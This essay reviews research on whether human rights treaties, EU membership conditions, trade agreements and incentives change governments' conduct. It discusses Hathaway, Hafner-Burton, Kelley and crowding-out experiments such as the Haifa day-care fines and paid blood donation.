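Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied how women gained the vote in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. Event-history analysis, the usual method for such questions, estimates the chance that a country that has not yet made a change will do so in a given year. If 40 countries still exclude women at the start of a year and four of them change the law, the rate for that year is 10%. Researchers can then test whether the rate is higher for countries with, for example, a strong women's movement or many ties to international organizations. Countries that hold out for decades also count as evidence, because they lower the rate in each year that they do not change.

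Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan found that, as the twentieth century went on, the adoption of women's suffrage depended less on national political and organizational factors and more on international links. They conclude that governments had come to take women's suffrage for granted as part of citizenship. One would expect this shift if early adopters acted for local reasons and later ones copied them.

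Teele, a political scientist, gives more weight to domestic politics. Women gained the vote gradually in a plurality of cases, and she argues that in those cases politicians who faced competition supported reform if they believed women would mostly vote for their party. The two explanations may largely describe different countries. A party fighting for its seats has to consider how new voters will behave, whereas the founders of a state that became independent in 1960 were writing a new constitution at a time when leaving women out would have looked strange. The growing importance of international links is only indirect evidence of acculturation, because those links also carry arguments and material pressure.

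### When the law changes and conduct does not

A government can grant its citizens the right to vote but allow only one party to stand, so the right means little. World-society researchers expect lasting differences like this between the norms a government formally adopts and what it does, and call them *decoupling*. Passing a law may be enough to satisfy other governments, so a government may not spend the money to retrain its police.

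Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expect decoupling to become more common as a treaty spreads, because once staying out makes a state look deviant, governments become more likely to join without the will or capacity to comply. Guatemala had joined all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, but abuses there reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had joined five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic. More generally, states with very bad records tend to ratify human rights treaties at about the same rate as states with good ones, according to Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*.

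In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) tried to measure the gap across 166 countries over nearly forty years. She examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of men in the legislature. For fair trials, her team read the US State Department's reports for every third year from 1985 to 1997 and scored each country on points such as access to a lawyer and the right to appeal.

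The table gives some of her results. Lower figures mean better conduct. The last column controls for war, income, democracy, population and other influences, including the country's score in the previous year.

| Treaty | Conduct measured | Average, members | Average, non-members | Members' conduct after allowing for other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | civil liberties | 3.77 | 4.66 | no clear difference |
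| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | fair trials | 2.15 | 2.42 | no clear difference |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | men in the legislature | 91% | 93% | no clear difference |
| UN Torture Convention | torture | 2.70 | 2.76 | worse in one version |
| Genocide Convention | genocide | 0.074 | 0.093 | worse in one version |
| American Torture Convention | torture | 3.26 | 2.96 | worse |

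On simple averages, members of the UN treaties mostly behaved better than non-members, though only slightly better on torture. Much of that advantage disappeared once Hathaway controlled for other differences between the two groups. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than expected. Two regional treaties each seemed to improve one kind of conduct, but these results changed when she altered the statistical model.

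The results that count against treaties are fragile too. Hathaway ran many of her analyses both with and without an adjustment for each country's lasting characteristics. Members of the Genocide Convention did significantly worse only with the adjustment, while members of the UN Torture Convention did significantly worse only without it. She also found signs that ratification was associated with better conduct in full democracies, where those that ratified the women's convention tended to have slightly fewer men in the legislature.

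Her explanation is that ratifying a treaty binds a government legally and also announces its position to other governments. If hardly anyone checks whether the government complies, it gets credit for the announcement alone. Suppose the president of the invented country that holds suspects for six months signs a fair-trial treaty. Other leaders applaud, his foreign critics turn their attention to another country, and he faces less pressure to shorten detention than before.

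### Does joining a treaty make repression worse?

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the most serious cases "radical decoupling", in which a government uses its treaty membership as a shield while it becomes more repressive. They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and gave each a yearly score from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), based on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The more of the six UN treaties a state had joined, the worse its score tended to be.

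This result weakens when they account for whatever made some years worse than others everywhere. In their main model, the coefficient for the number of treaties is −0.069, with a standard error of 0.02. Researchers normally treat a coefficient as more than chance if it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is more than three times as large. In a model that adjusts for each year but leaves out the state's past conduct, the coefficient shrinks to −0.034, with a standard error of 0.024, which is below that threshold. The adjustment matters because the average state was joining more treaties while the share of states reported as repressive was also growing, and the two trends could have risen together without either causing the other.

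Governments may also join a treaty because their conduct is getting worse and they want cover. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui got similar results when they used each state's circumstances from earlier years to explain its conduct. That rules out some kinds of reverse causation, but not the possibility that a government signs while already planning a crackdown. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui admit that they cannot tell whether membership encourages repression or merely fails to stop it.

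Better reporting could produce the same pattern. Suppose a country tortures 1,000 prisoners a year, and observers learn of half of them and record 500 cases. The country then joins a treaty and lets inspectors into its prisons. The next year it tortures 800 prisoners, and observers learn of 70% of them. Recorded cases rise to 560, although torture has fallen by a fifth.

Hathaway accepts that this could have affected her results. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested for it by drawing a random sample of 15 states and reading the State Department's reports on those that had joined the UN Torture Convention. The reports contained no more words about torture three years after a state joined than three years before, and the kind of information in them did not change consistently. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, and a report can include worse facts without becoming longer.

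Comparing members with non-members may also understate the effect of treaties. If treaties help to spread a norm against torture, they may restrain governments that never signed them. Members would then look no better than non-members even though both had improved. Hathaway raises this possibility, but her method could not have detected such an effect.

The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that joining a human rights treaty by itself reliably improves a government's conduct. The evidence that joining makes conduct worse is much weaker.

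### Whether shallow adoption deepens

Goodman and Jinks see symbolic adoption as a possible first step, since other governments should gradually give less credit for signatures alone. Both statistical studies offer some evidence on this because they count the years since a state joined each treaty. If commitments usually deepened, states that had been members longer should have behaved better than newer members. Hathaway found no reliable sign of this. In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's analysis of individual treaties, longer membership was associated with significantly more repression for five of the six, though they did not adjust these results for the year.

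These findings make quick deepening unlikely, but they are a poor test of slow deepening. The UN Torture Convention came into force in 1987, so Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui could follow its members for at most twelve years. Goodman and Jinks thought that a global human rights culture might take twenty to forty years. Counting years this way also assumes that every extra year has a similar effect, which would not be true of a country that got worse for ten years and then improved.

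Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that an empty promise could come to matter because activists can cite a treaty against the government that signed it, and can ask foreign organizations for help if the government ignores them. Chilean campaigners, for example, publicized disappearances with Amnesty International's help. In the paper's statistical analysis, states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organizations had better scores, and this result held after adjusting for each year.

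It is less clear that the activists caused the improvement. The measure counts memberships in many kinds of international organizations, averaging 495 per state with a maximum of 3,127, so most were almost certainly not in human rights groups. A government that tolerates thousands of foreign connections is probably less repressive to begin with. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui control for income, trade and democracy, but those controls may not capture all of the difference.

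The effect of a treaty probably also depends on a country's politics. Simmons, in *Civil Rights in International Law*, concludes that treaties can influence conduct when a country's politics are fluid, but cannot turn autocracies into reliable protectors of civil liberties. Just after a dictator falls, a new judge might use a treaty the dictator signed to free a prisoner, but a judge who tried this while the dictator was still in power would probably lose his job. Averaging a treaty's effect across all its members would hide this difference.

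### Public grades and the money behind them

Governments can only stop rewarding empty promises if they know which ones are empty. Hathaway contrasts human rights treaties with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which limits a government's freedom to restrict payments abroad. Information about compliance with Article VIII is readily available, and Simmons has found that accepting the article significantly affects what governments do. But breaking this promise may also scare off foreign business, so a government risks more than its reputation.

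The same problem arises with the United States' annual rankings of how well other countries fight human trafficking. A government in the lowest category may lose some American aid. If it then makes trafficking a crime, it may have done so because it was embarrassed by the ranking, worried about losing aid, or both.

To separate the two, a researcher could compare governments that depend on American aid with governments that receive none. If both groups reacted to bad grades in the same way, the threat to aid could not be the main reason. The researcher could also look at middling grades, which embarrass a government but carry no penalty. Neither comparison would be perfect, because a middling grade may warn of a penalty to come, and a country that receives no aid may still worry about investors.

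### Defiance and displacement

Public criticism can also harden a government's position, especially when it comes from a rival, because a president can then dismiss it at home as an insult to the nation. Similarly, in Hulvey's experiment, naming China as a proposal's sponsor reduced support for it among officials from democracies. But criticism from a friendly state can also be received badly, as when Brazil responded to American criticism by giving up American military aid.

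Friendly governments also risk damaging a relationship by criticizing, so they may keep quiet and leave the criticism to governments whose opinion matters less. Condemnation may also become less effective with repetition. A president who has already lost the group's respect has little standing left to protect, and voters may admire him for standing up to foreigners. It is hard to tell how often this happens because critics tend to speak up when abuses are increasing, and conduct that worsens after criticism might have worsened anyway.

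A government may instead respond to pressure by replacing the abuse that attracts attention with another. If police who expect accusations of torture start making prisoners disappear, Hathaway's torture score will improve although the prisoners are no safer. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's scale should register this change, because it includes disappearances, but it would not register a switch from imprisoning journalists to ruining their newspapers with tax inspections.

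A rise in one abuse after a fall in another does not prove that the government has replaced one with the other. Suppose foreign criticism persuades the police to stop torturing suspects in the same year that a rebellion breaks out and the army begins killing villagers. The rebellion alone may have led to the killings. To show displacement, a researcher would need evidence that the army would have killed fewer people if the police had kept torturing suspects.

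## Studies that test the three mechanisms against each other

Because fear, conviction and conformity can all produce the same law, researchers have to look for evidence that should differ with the motive.

| Evidence | Coercion | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons officials give | principle in public, cost in private | the same reasons in public and in private | what respected countries do, with few reasons for the rule itself |
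| Timing of the reform | soon after a threat or just before a deadline | after officials have discussed the question | after other members of the group have changed |
| Conduct once the incentive ends | relapse is likely | the reform lasts while the same people hold office | the reform lasts while the group keeps the norm |
| Which countries reform | those that depend on the sender | those whose officials heard the argument | those with close ties to earlier adopters, whatever their local needs |

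None of these signs is conclusive. A minister may agree with an unpopular reform and still tell voters that foreigners forced it on him. A cabinet that was already convinced may simply act sooner because of a deadline, and a law may stay in force through inertia after the threat that led to it has gone.

The last row is especially hard to interpret, because neighbours can change policy one after another for several reasons. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguish four ways that policies spread between countries: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Emulation is close to acculturation. Learning overlaps with persuasion, though a government can learn from another country's results without anyone arguing with it.

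Goodman and Jinks's typology has no category for competition. If a neighbour shortens detention and foreign clothing firms move their orders there, the invented country may do the same to win the orders back. Its motive is material, although nobody has threatened it. A researcher who knew only that one country had reformed after its neighbour might mistake competition for conformity.

### Tracing a decision step by step

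Process tracing is a common way to find out why and when a decision was made. The researcher reconstructs the decision from minutes, drafts, letters and interviews, and compares each step with what one would expect under each explanation. Suppose the minutes show that the justice minister rejected a three-day limit in March, a trading partner threatened the country's textile trade in April, and the minister accepted the limit in May after asking how many jobs were at risk. This sequence favours coercion. If he had instead accepted the limit in February, citing false confessions, the April threat could not explain his decision.

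Checkel, who used this method in Germany and Ukraine, adds a test for copying. Officials who merely imitated others should give few reasons for the policy in any setting, because they adopted it to avoid working out their own. He also cites a warning from Hurd, another political scientist, that one can construct a self-interested explanation for almost any behaviour. Such an explanation is credible only if it accounts for people's actual motives better than rival explanations do.

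The method depends on records that may be secret or missing, and on accounts from participants who may want to look principled or tough. It is also slow, so a researcher can rarely trace more than a few decisions. Researchers can also easily find the mechanism they set out to find. Goodman and Jinks therefore recommend that case studies account for all three mechanisms, and that researchers use the details of a single case to form hypotheses they can test on many countries.

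### Minority laws in four countries that wanted to join Europe

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, combined case studies with a larger comparison. She studied how laws in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania treated ethnic minorities between 1991 and 1999, on issues such as citizenship, language and schooling. Latvia and Estonia had large Russian-speaking minorities, many of whose members had no citizenship, while Slovakia and Romania had Hungarian minorities.

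The European Union (EU), the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) pressed these governments to change their laws. All three used visits, letters and public criticism. The EU and the Council of Europe sometimes also made membership depend on a particular law. The OSCE could not do this, because the four countries already belonged to it.

Kelley interviewed 76 people and divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. She coded each case's outcome as compatible, partly compatible or incompatible with international standards. She counted a case as conditionality only if an organization explicitly tied the issue to membership.

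| What the organizations did | Cases | Compatible | Partly compatible | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Argument and social pressure only | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| A membership condition, plus argument and social pressure | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

When the organizations set a membership condition, the outcome was compatible in 74% of cases. When they used only argument and social pressure, it was compatible in 8%, no better than the 10% for cases in which they did nothing.

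This somewhat understates the effect of argument and social pressure, because the organizations tended to step in where domestic opposition was strong. When Kelley accounted for opposition, these softer methods had a measurable effect, mainly where few politicians objected. Against strong opposition, the chance of a compatible outcome in her model was 3% with the softer methods alone and 57% with a membership condition as well.

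The timing of events in Estonia also points to coercion. The OSCE had been urging the government since 1992 to let stateless children become citizens. Its high commissioner on national minorities, Max van der Stoel, asked again in April 1997, and the prime minister said the principles of the citizenship law would not change. In July the EU took up the request in its report on the candidate countries. The cabinet agreed to discuss an amendment on 9 December, a few days before EU leaders met to choose which countries to invite to membership talks. Parliament then stalled. In November 1998 the EU called the delay regrettable in a new report, and parliament passed the amendment the next month.

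Politicians' statements fit this too. Liia Hanni, a member of the Estonian parliament, acknowledged that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership. Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who were very polite to van der Stoel in meetings but mocked his suggestions after he left.

The Slovak case is less clear. In 1996 the parliament twice voted to make it a crime to organize "subversive" rallies, and the president sent the law back both times. The third attempt failed in February 1997 because some members of the governing coalition defected. Kelley doubts that anyone had persuaded them, because only a few months had passed, the organizations had made little effort to change minds in that time, and the new text was milder and should have been easier to support.

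That is a good argument against persuasion, but it supports coercion less well, because the EU had linked the law to membership months before the second vote and parliament passed it anyway. Kelley answers that the EU was due to publish its assessment of Slovakia in the summer of 1997, so the threat had become more pressing by February. This may be right, but the explanation then depends on how near a deadline has to be before politicians take it seriously.

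### What a membership condition offers

Whether a state complies depends heavily on when it gets the reward, as Latvia and Romania show. In 1994, when some 700,000 residents of Latvia had no citizenship, its parliament wanted a quota that would have let about 2,000 people a year become citizens. The Council of Europe made clear that Latvia could not join with such a law. Parliament passed the quota in June and replaced it in July. Romania had joined in 1993 after promising a law on minorities, but never passed one.

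Kelley presents the Romanian case as a failure of argument and shaming. A simple account of incentives would also predict this outcome, because Romania had already received its reward.

In the Latvian case, joining the Council of Europe brought standing more obviously than money. According to Kelley, Latvia was keen to keep pace with Estonia, which was already a member, and its prime minister called Europe "the only place where Latvia can survive". Latvia may have expected joining to lead to material benefits later, including EU membership. But a government that reforms because it cannot bear to be excluded from a group it admires is responding at least partly to acculturation. Kelley treats membership conditions as a way of changing costs and benefits, so her results may attribute some of the effect of status to material incentives.

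Kelley's category of argument and social pressure also combines persuasion with acculturation, so we cannot tell from her figures which of the two worked better. We also cannot tell what a membership condition would have achieved alone, because the organizations never used one without the softer methods. To address this, Kelley examines individual cases and asks whether the law would have changed without the visits and letters. She concludes that conditions supplied the motive for changing the law, while argument often shaped its content. Latvia, for example, replaced its quota with a system that the European organizations had helped to devise.

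This is a reasonable reading, but it depends on judgements about what would have happened otherwise. Years of argument may have made it easier for governments to give way once the EU added a condition. Kelley considers such delayed effects and points to issues on which governments resisted years of argument and gave way only after a condition was added. This shows that argument was not enough, but not whether the condition would have worked as quickly on a government that had never heard the argument.

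### Compliance before and after accession

Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, offers a similar explanation for Central and Eastern Europe as a whole. He treats socialization as reinforcement, in which a government keeps to a norm if, over a long period, compliance does it more good than harm at home and abroad. He argues that in countries which had violated liberal norms, the prospect of joining the EU or NATO was necessary for sustained compliance. That prospect was not always sufficient, since Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar refused to restore bilingual school certificates even when the EU tied the issue to membership.

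Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier have compared this "external incentives model" with two alternatives. In social learning, a government adopts EU rules because it comes to see them as appropriate. In lesson-drawing, it adopts them because its own policy has failed and it expects them to work better. A government drawing lessons needs no pressure, so it should adopt useful rules even if the EU never asked for them.

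One puzzle for the incentive account is why such a distant reward worked. The political damage to candidates was immediate, while membership was years away and uncertain. Kelley expected this to weaken the incentive and was surprised by how little it did. In a review of research on postcommunist countries, Jacoby (2011) identifies lengthening politicians' time horizons as one of the three main functions of outside actors. A series of summits and annual reports might do this by giving politicians something to gain or lose every few months.

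These explanations should differ most in what they predict after a country has joined, because the EU can no longer withhold membership. Kelley found no government that reversed its reforms. But when she was writing, three of her four countries were preparing to enter the EU in May 2004 and Romania was still waiting, so she could not observe how they behaved once the incentive was gone. She also thinks continued monitoring made it embarrassing to reverse the reforms.

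Hungary and Poland, which joined the EU in the same year, later weakened the independence of their courts. The EU could still withhold money from them, but this gave it less leverage than it had over candidates. Their conduct looks like the relapse one would expect after coerced reform, but it would also be consistent with persuasion if the officials who had accepted the norm were no longer in charge. Because it concerns courts, it is also little evidence of whether the minority laws that Kelley studied would last.

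### Trade agreements with and without penalties

Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* extends the comparison beyond Europe, using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. It divides trade agreements that mention human rights into "hard" ones, which let one party withdraw benefits if another violates human rights, and "soft" ones, which only state principles. The trade bloc for eastern and southern Africa, for instance, recognizes human rights in its treaty but took no formal notice of state terror in Zimbabwe. Hafner-Burton classes soft agreements and most human rights treaties as instruments of persuasion, and hard agreements as instruments of coercion.

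Her cases include Rwanda, which belonged to a hard agreement with the European Community. After the 1994 genocide, the Community set aside money for reconstruction on condition that the new government respected basic rights. Before the first payment, the Rwandan army cleared a refugee camp and killed many people there. The Community withheld the money and demanded an investigation and arrests. The government resisted at first, but in 1995 it agreed to prosecute those responsible, and the Community conditionally resumed the aid. This is good evidence of coercion, though the Community applied pressure through aid rather than access to its market.

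In the statistical analysis, states that belonged to a hard agreement were somewhat less repressive the following year. A state at the second-worst level on a five-point scale had about a 44% chance of improving within a year if it belonged to no hard agreement, and membership raised that chance by about six percentage points. Joining the main treaties on torture and civil rights made no clear difference, as Hathaway had also found.

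The figures give less support to the claim that hard agreements work better than soft ones. In Hafner-Burton's main model, where negative coefficients mean less repression, the coefficient is −0.255 for hard agreements (standard error 0.12) and −0.265 for soft agreements (standard error 0.16). The estimated effects are about the same size, but only the one for hard agreements is statistically significant. The estimate for soft agreements is less precise, probably because only about half as many observations involve one. These results are compatible with enforcement mattering a great deal or hardly at all.

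Selection is another difficulty. Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, argue that a government that expects to torture prisoners will refuse a clause that could reduce its trade, so the governments that accept such clauses are mostly those that would have behaved well anyway. They collected new data up to 2009, matched states to allow for this selection, and found that the agreements were unlikely to have any effect on human rights.

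Hafner-Burton anticipated this objection, reporting that repressive governments joined hard agreements about as often as other governments. Spilker and Böhmelt reply that she also found democracies more likely to join, and that democracies tend to respect human rights. They compare two 2003 EU agreements, one with Chile that had enforceable standards and one with Egypt that they say had none. Egypt is a doubtful example, since Hafner-Burton names the EU's association agreements with Mediterranean countries as a typical case of hard standards. Some of the disagreement may come from how each side classified the agreements.

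The selection argument makes the average effect uncertain, but it does not explain away the individual cases. Togo, Fiji and Niger all joined hard agreements and then violated them, which a government with perfect foresight would not have done. All three made reforms after the Community suspended cooperation or threatened to. A demand may also have an effect before anyone signs, if a government reforms its prisons to get the agreement. Comparing members with similar non-members could then miss the effect, because the reformed government would look like one that had never needed pressure.

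### How far these results apply outside Europe's neighbourhood

Most of this evidence concerns small or poor states dealing with a much richer bloc. Estonia had 1.4 million people and Latvia 2.6 million, and both badly wanted to join the EU, which had little to lose by turning them away. Hafner-Burton's wider sample only partly avoids this problem. Only 12% of the states in a hard agreement had no trade agreement with the EU, and all her detailed cases involve Europe or the United States. Her result held when she controlled for the number of agreements each state shared with the EU, but she found no strong case evidence either way on hard agreements elsewhere.

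Conditions on money have a poorer record than conditions on membership. Kelley reviews research on loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and finds no statistically significant link between the loans' conditions and borrowers' reforms. She suggests that the European organizations did better partly because they usually told governments which problem to solve and left them to negotiate the solution at home.

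Kelley expects her findings to apply best to other countries waiting to join the EU, such as Turkey and the Balkan states, and perhaps to organizations such as NATO and the World Trade Organization. They are a poor guide to how governments behave when they can do without membership. Zimbabwe gave up the benefits of its agreement rather than reform. Hafner-Burton notes that the governments offering benefits to China and Russia lacked the political resolve to withhold them.

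## When penalties and payments weaken or strengthen commitment

The governments in Kelley's study that faced a membership condition also heard arguments for the same reform. An incentive can give a government another reason to reform, but it can also change how much the government's own reason matters to it. Economists say that an incentive *crowds out* an actor's own motive when it weakens that motive, and *crowds in* the motive when it strengthens it.

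The social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. According to Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow considered this claim but assumed that the effects of payment and altruism add together.

Another economist, Thomas Schelling, worked for the US president's office in the early 1950s. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) quotes his memory of Friday meetings at the White House that ran late and resumed on Saturday morning. Nobody objected, because the work made the staff feel important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". The staff may have lost their enthusiasm, but the chairman may also have stopped calling meetings that now cost money.

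### Adding up the effects of a penalty

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat the total effect of an incentive as the sum of its direct effect on the actor's costs and benefits and any change it causes in the actor's own motive. When the incentive weakens that motive, which is called crowding out, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. If the loss of motive is larger than the direct effect, the incentive backfires.

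Long detention is worth $30 million a year to the cabinet of the invented country. Suppose the cabinet has stopped it because it now thinks the practice wrong, and would give up as much as $35 million a year to avoid it. The cabinet therefore keeps the three-day limit without outside pressure. To make sure the limit holds, a trading partner announces a tariff on the country's textiles for any year in which the police break it. The cabinet begins to see detention as a trade question, and the amount it would give up for moral reasons falls by $15 million a year, whatever the size of the tariff.

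| Expected penalty ($ million) | Cabinet's own motive ($ million) | Total reason to comply ($ million) | Gain from violation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 30 | complies |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 | violates |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 | complies |

The small penalty changes the total by 5 − 15 = −$10 million, and the large one by 20 − 15 = +$5 million. The partner needs an expected penalty of more than $10 million to stop the cabinet from going back to long detention, and more than $15 million to do better than it would with no penalty.

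The loss may grow with the penalty, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite experiments in which people with stronger motives of their own lost more. A cabinet whose own motive was worth only $7 million, and which lost the same share of it, would lose $3 million. A $5 million penalty would then raise its total reason to comply from $7 million to $9 million, which is still far too little. A weak penalty is therefore most dangerous for governments that already have strong motives of their own to comply.

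If the partner drops the tariff, the cabinet will keep the limit only if the $15 million of motivation it lost comes back. Otherwise it will return to long detention, which it would not have done if the partner had never intervened. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who both moved to Italy, compare temporary and lasting changes in motivation with their own eating habits. A foreigner who eats a lot of pasta there may have only adapted to the situation and return to potatoes at home, or may have acquired a lasting taste for pasta.

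### Why an incentive might weaken a motive

One explanation is that a penalty makes a duty look like something a government can pay to break. A cabinet facing tariffs for detaining people without bringing them before a judge, for example, may stop asking whether the practice is right and ask only whether it is worth the tariff. Psychologists use the term "moral disengagement" for setting ethical standards aside because the situation seems to call for calculation.

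Officials may also take a penalty as a sign that the partner expects them to cheat or wants to protect its own textile industry, and either thought could make them less willing to cooperate. Even without such suspicions, people may dislike being controlled. In an experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, children under two eagerly helped an adult get an object that was out of reach. After the adult rewarded them with a toy, their rate of helping fell by 40%. The toy was unlikely to offend them, so the reward may have changed helping from something they chose to do into something they did to please an adult.

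An incentive can also remove the chance to show good character. Giving to charity looks less generous when the donor gets a tax break for it. This could weaken acculturation in particular. If the president shortened detention to impress other leaders, but they believe he did it for an aid payment, the reform earns him little respect.

Each explanation predicts something different. If officials resent distrust, a penalty from a neutral court should do less harm than the same penalty from a commercial rival. If they want credit for good character, an incentive nobody else knows about should do no harm. If incentives make them treat a duty as a transaction, even a secret incentive could do harm, because the officials themselves would know about it.

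### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known experiment on crowding out concerns parents who collected their children late. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. The contract did not mention any consequence for parents who came late.

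For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
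|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the centres with the fine, late arrivals rose over the first few weeks, levelled off at roughly double their earlier rate, and did not fall when the fine ended. There was no comparable rise in the other four centres.

The usual explanation is that, before the fine, parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe the fine as a price that turned the extra care into a commodity. Parents who had come to see the care as something they bought would not necessarily feel guilty again when the fine ended.

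But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and the manager might eventually have refused to take their child. When she introduced a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst she would do. They tested how she reacted to more lateness, found that she did nothing further, and came later still. Removing the fine did not restore their earlier fear that she would refuse their child.

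On this account, the fine lowered the penalty parents expected but did not change their motives. Both explanations predict that late arrivals will rise and stay high after the fine is removed, so counting them cannot show which is right. A treaty might do better without fines if small fines destroy a sense of duty. But if they only show that nothing worse will follow, the treaty could keep them and add a credible threat of a harsher penalty for repeated violations.

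The experiment also covered only ten centres in one part of one city. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

### A nuclear-waste site in Switzerland

To test whether payment causes crowding out, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents if they would accept a nuclear-waste site nearby. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents were willing without compensation, but only 24.6% were willing when offered money. In another survey, of 206 residents, the figure fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Raising the offer made no difference.

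This looks like the loss of a civic motive. Residents may have been willing to accept the site as their share of a national duty, but not in exchange for money. But an offer of money might also make a site seem more dangerous, which would reduce acceptance without weakening anyone's sense of duty. And if residents were weighing money against duty, higher offers should have won some of them back. They may have rejected any payment at all, or given little thought to hypothetical amounts.

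### Fifty experiments, and some that crowd in

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty studies in which economists had more than 26,000 people from 36 countries play games for real money. These games have an advantage over surveys because researchers can calculate what a purely self-interested player would do and compare it with what people actually do.

In one study, Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a common project. Self-interested players would have contributed 25 units each, but the students gave 37 on average. When the researchers offered a large bonus to the highest contributor, the self-interested amount rose to 50 units, and the students gave 53. The bonus increased contributions, but the amount students gave beyond self-interest fell from 12 units to 3. A small bonus produced no significant change.

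Another experiment fits the example of the two tariffs more closely. People said they were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate payment than for nothing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of money reduced willingness by 27%.

Incentives can also strengthen a motive, apparently because a sanction can show people that a norm is serious and that others mean to keep it. Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers play a game about sharing a natural resource, a problem much like one they faced in real life. Without any penalty, they took 44% less than self-interested players would. With a small fine for overuse, they took 55% less. In other games, players pay out of their own winnings to fine those who contribute nothing. These players clearly care about the norm, which is harder to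 believe of an official who profits from the fine.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found that 49% of the fifty studies had results consistent with framing effects, such as turning a duty into a price. In 29%, the incentive may have revealed something bad about the person who set it. In 25%, people may have resented being controlled, and in 18%, the incentive may have lastingly changed what people learn to value. The incentive strengthened the motive in 31%. These shares add up to more than 100% because many studies fit more than one explanation, and few researchers designed their experiments to distinguish between them.

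The shares are weak evidence of how often crowding out happens in ordinary life. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that all the games involve sharing or cooperation, so incentives always have some public spirit to affect. Surprising results may also be easier to publish.

The psychological literature is larger. Bolle cites a 1999 overview by Edward Deci and colleagues of 128 studies, which found overwhelming evidence of crowding out in several activities. But much of this research is about things people enjoy, such as children's painting, and may not apply to a police force that finds a three-day limit inconvenient.

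### Paying for blood

Field trials have mostly found that offering rewards increases blood donations, which suggests that crowding out is weaker than Titmuss feared. In *Rewarding Altruism*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim ran a trial with nearly 100,000 people in the United States, offering some of them gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 (the amounts given in Marginal Revolution's 2011 post of the same name). The rewards increased donations, and larger rewards had a larger effect. Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, partly because people had changed the timing of their donations, but the overall effect was positive.

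The same three economists later reviewed the field evidence in the journal *Science*. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes their main finding that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test. The economists found no effect on blood safety for any of the 15 rewards with safety data. In Italy, a paid day off raised annual donations by 40%, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects*.

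Macis attributes the conflict with earlier research to the methods of those earlier studies. The first evidence against payment came from uncontrolled studies of unrepresentative groups, and later evidence came from surveys and laboratory studies that asked hypothetical questions. This criticism also applies to the Swiss surveys and the sofa experiment, but not to the day-care study, in which parents paid actual fines.

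Some of the gains were smaller than they looked, because donors who switch from one blood drive to another add nothing to the total supply. Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything* quotes research on nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, in which a substantial part of the increase came from donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward.

The trials also show that the total effect of a reward is usually positive, but they do not rule out crowding out that makes it smaller than the direct effect, as with the German students. Two results are weak evidence of this. Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, found that only the more valuable rewards increased donations in Argentina. Goette and Stutzer, in *Blood Donations and Incentives*, found in a three-month trial with more than 10,000 previous donors that lottery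 tickets worked particularly well on less motivated donors, who had less motive to lose. Both results have simpler explanations, since a small reward may not be worth the trip and committed donors may already give as often as they can.

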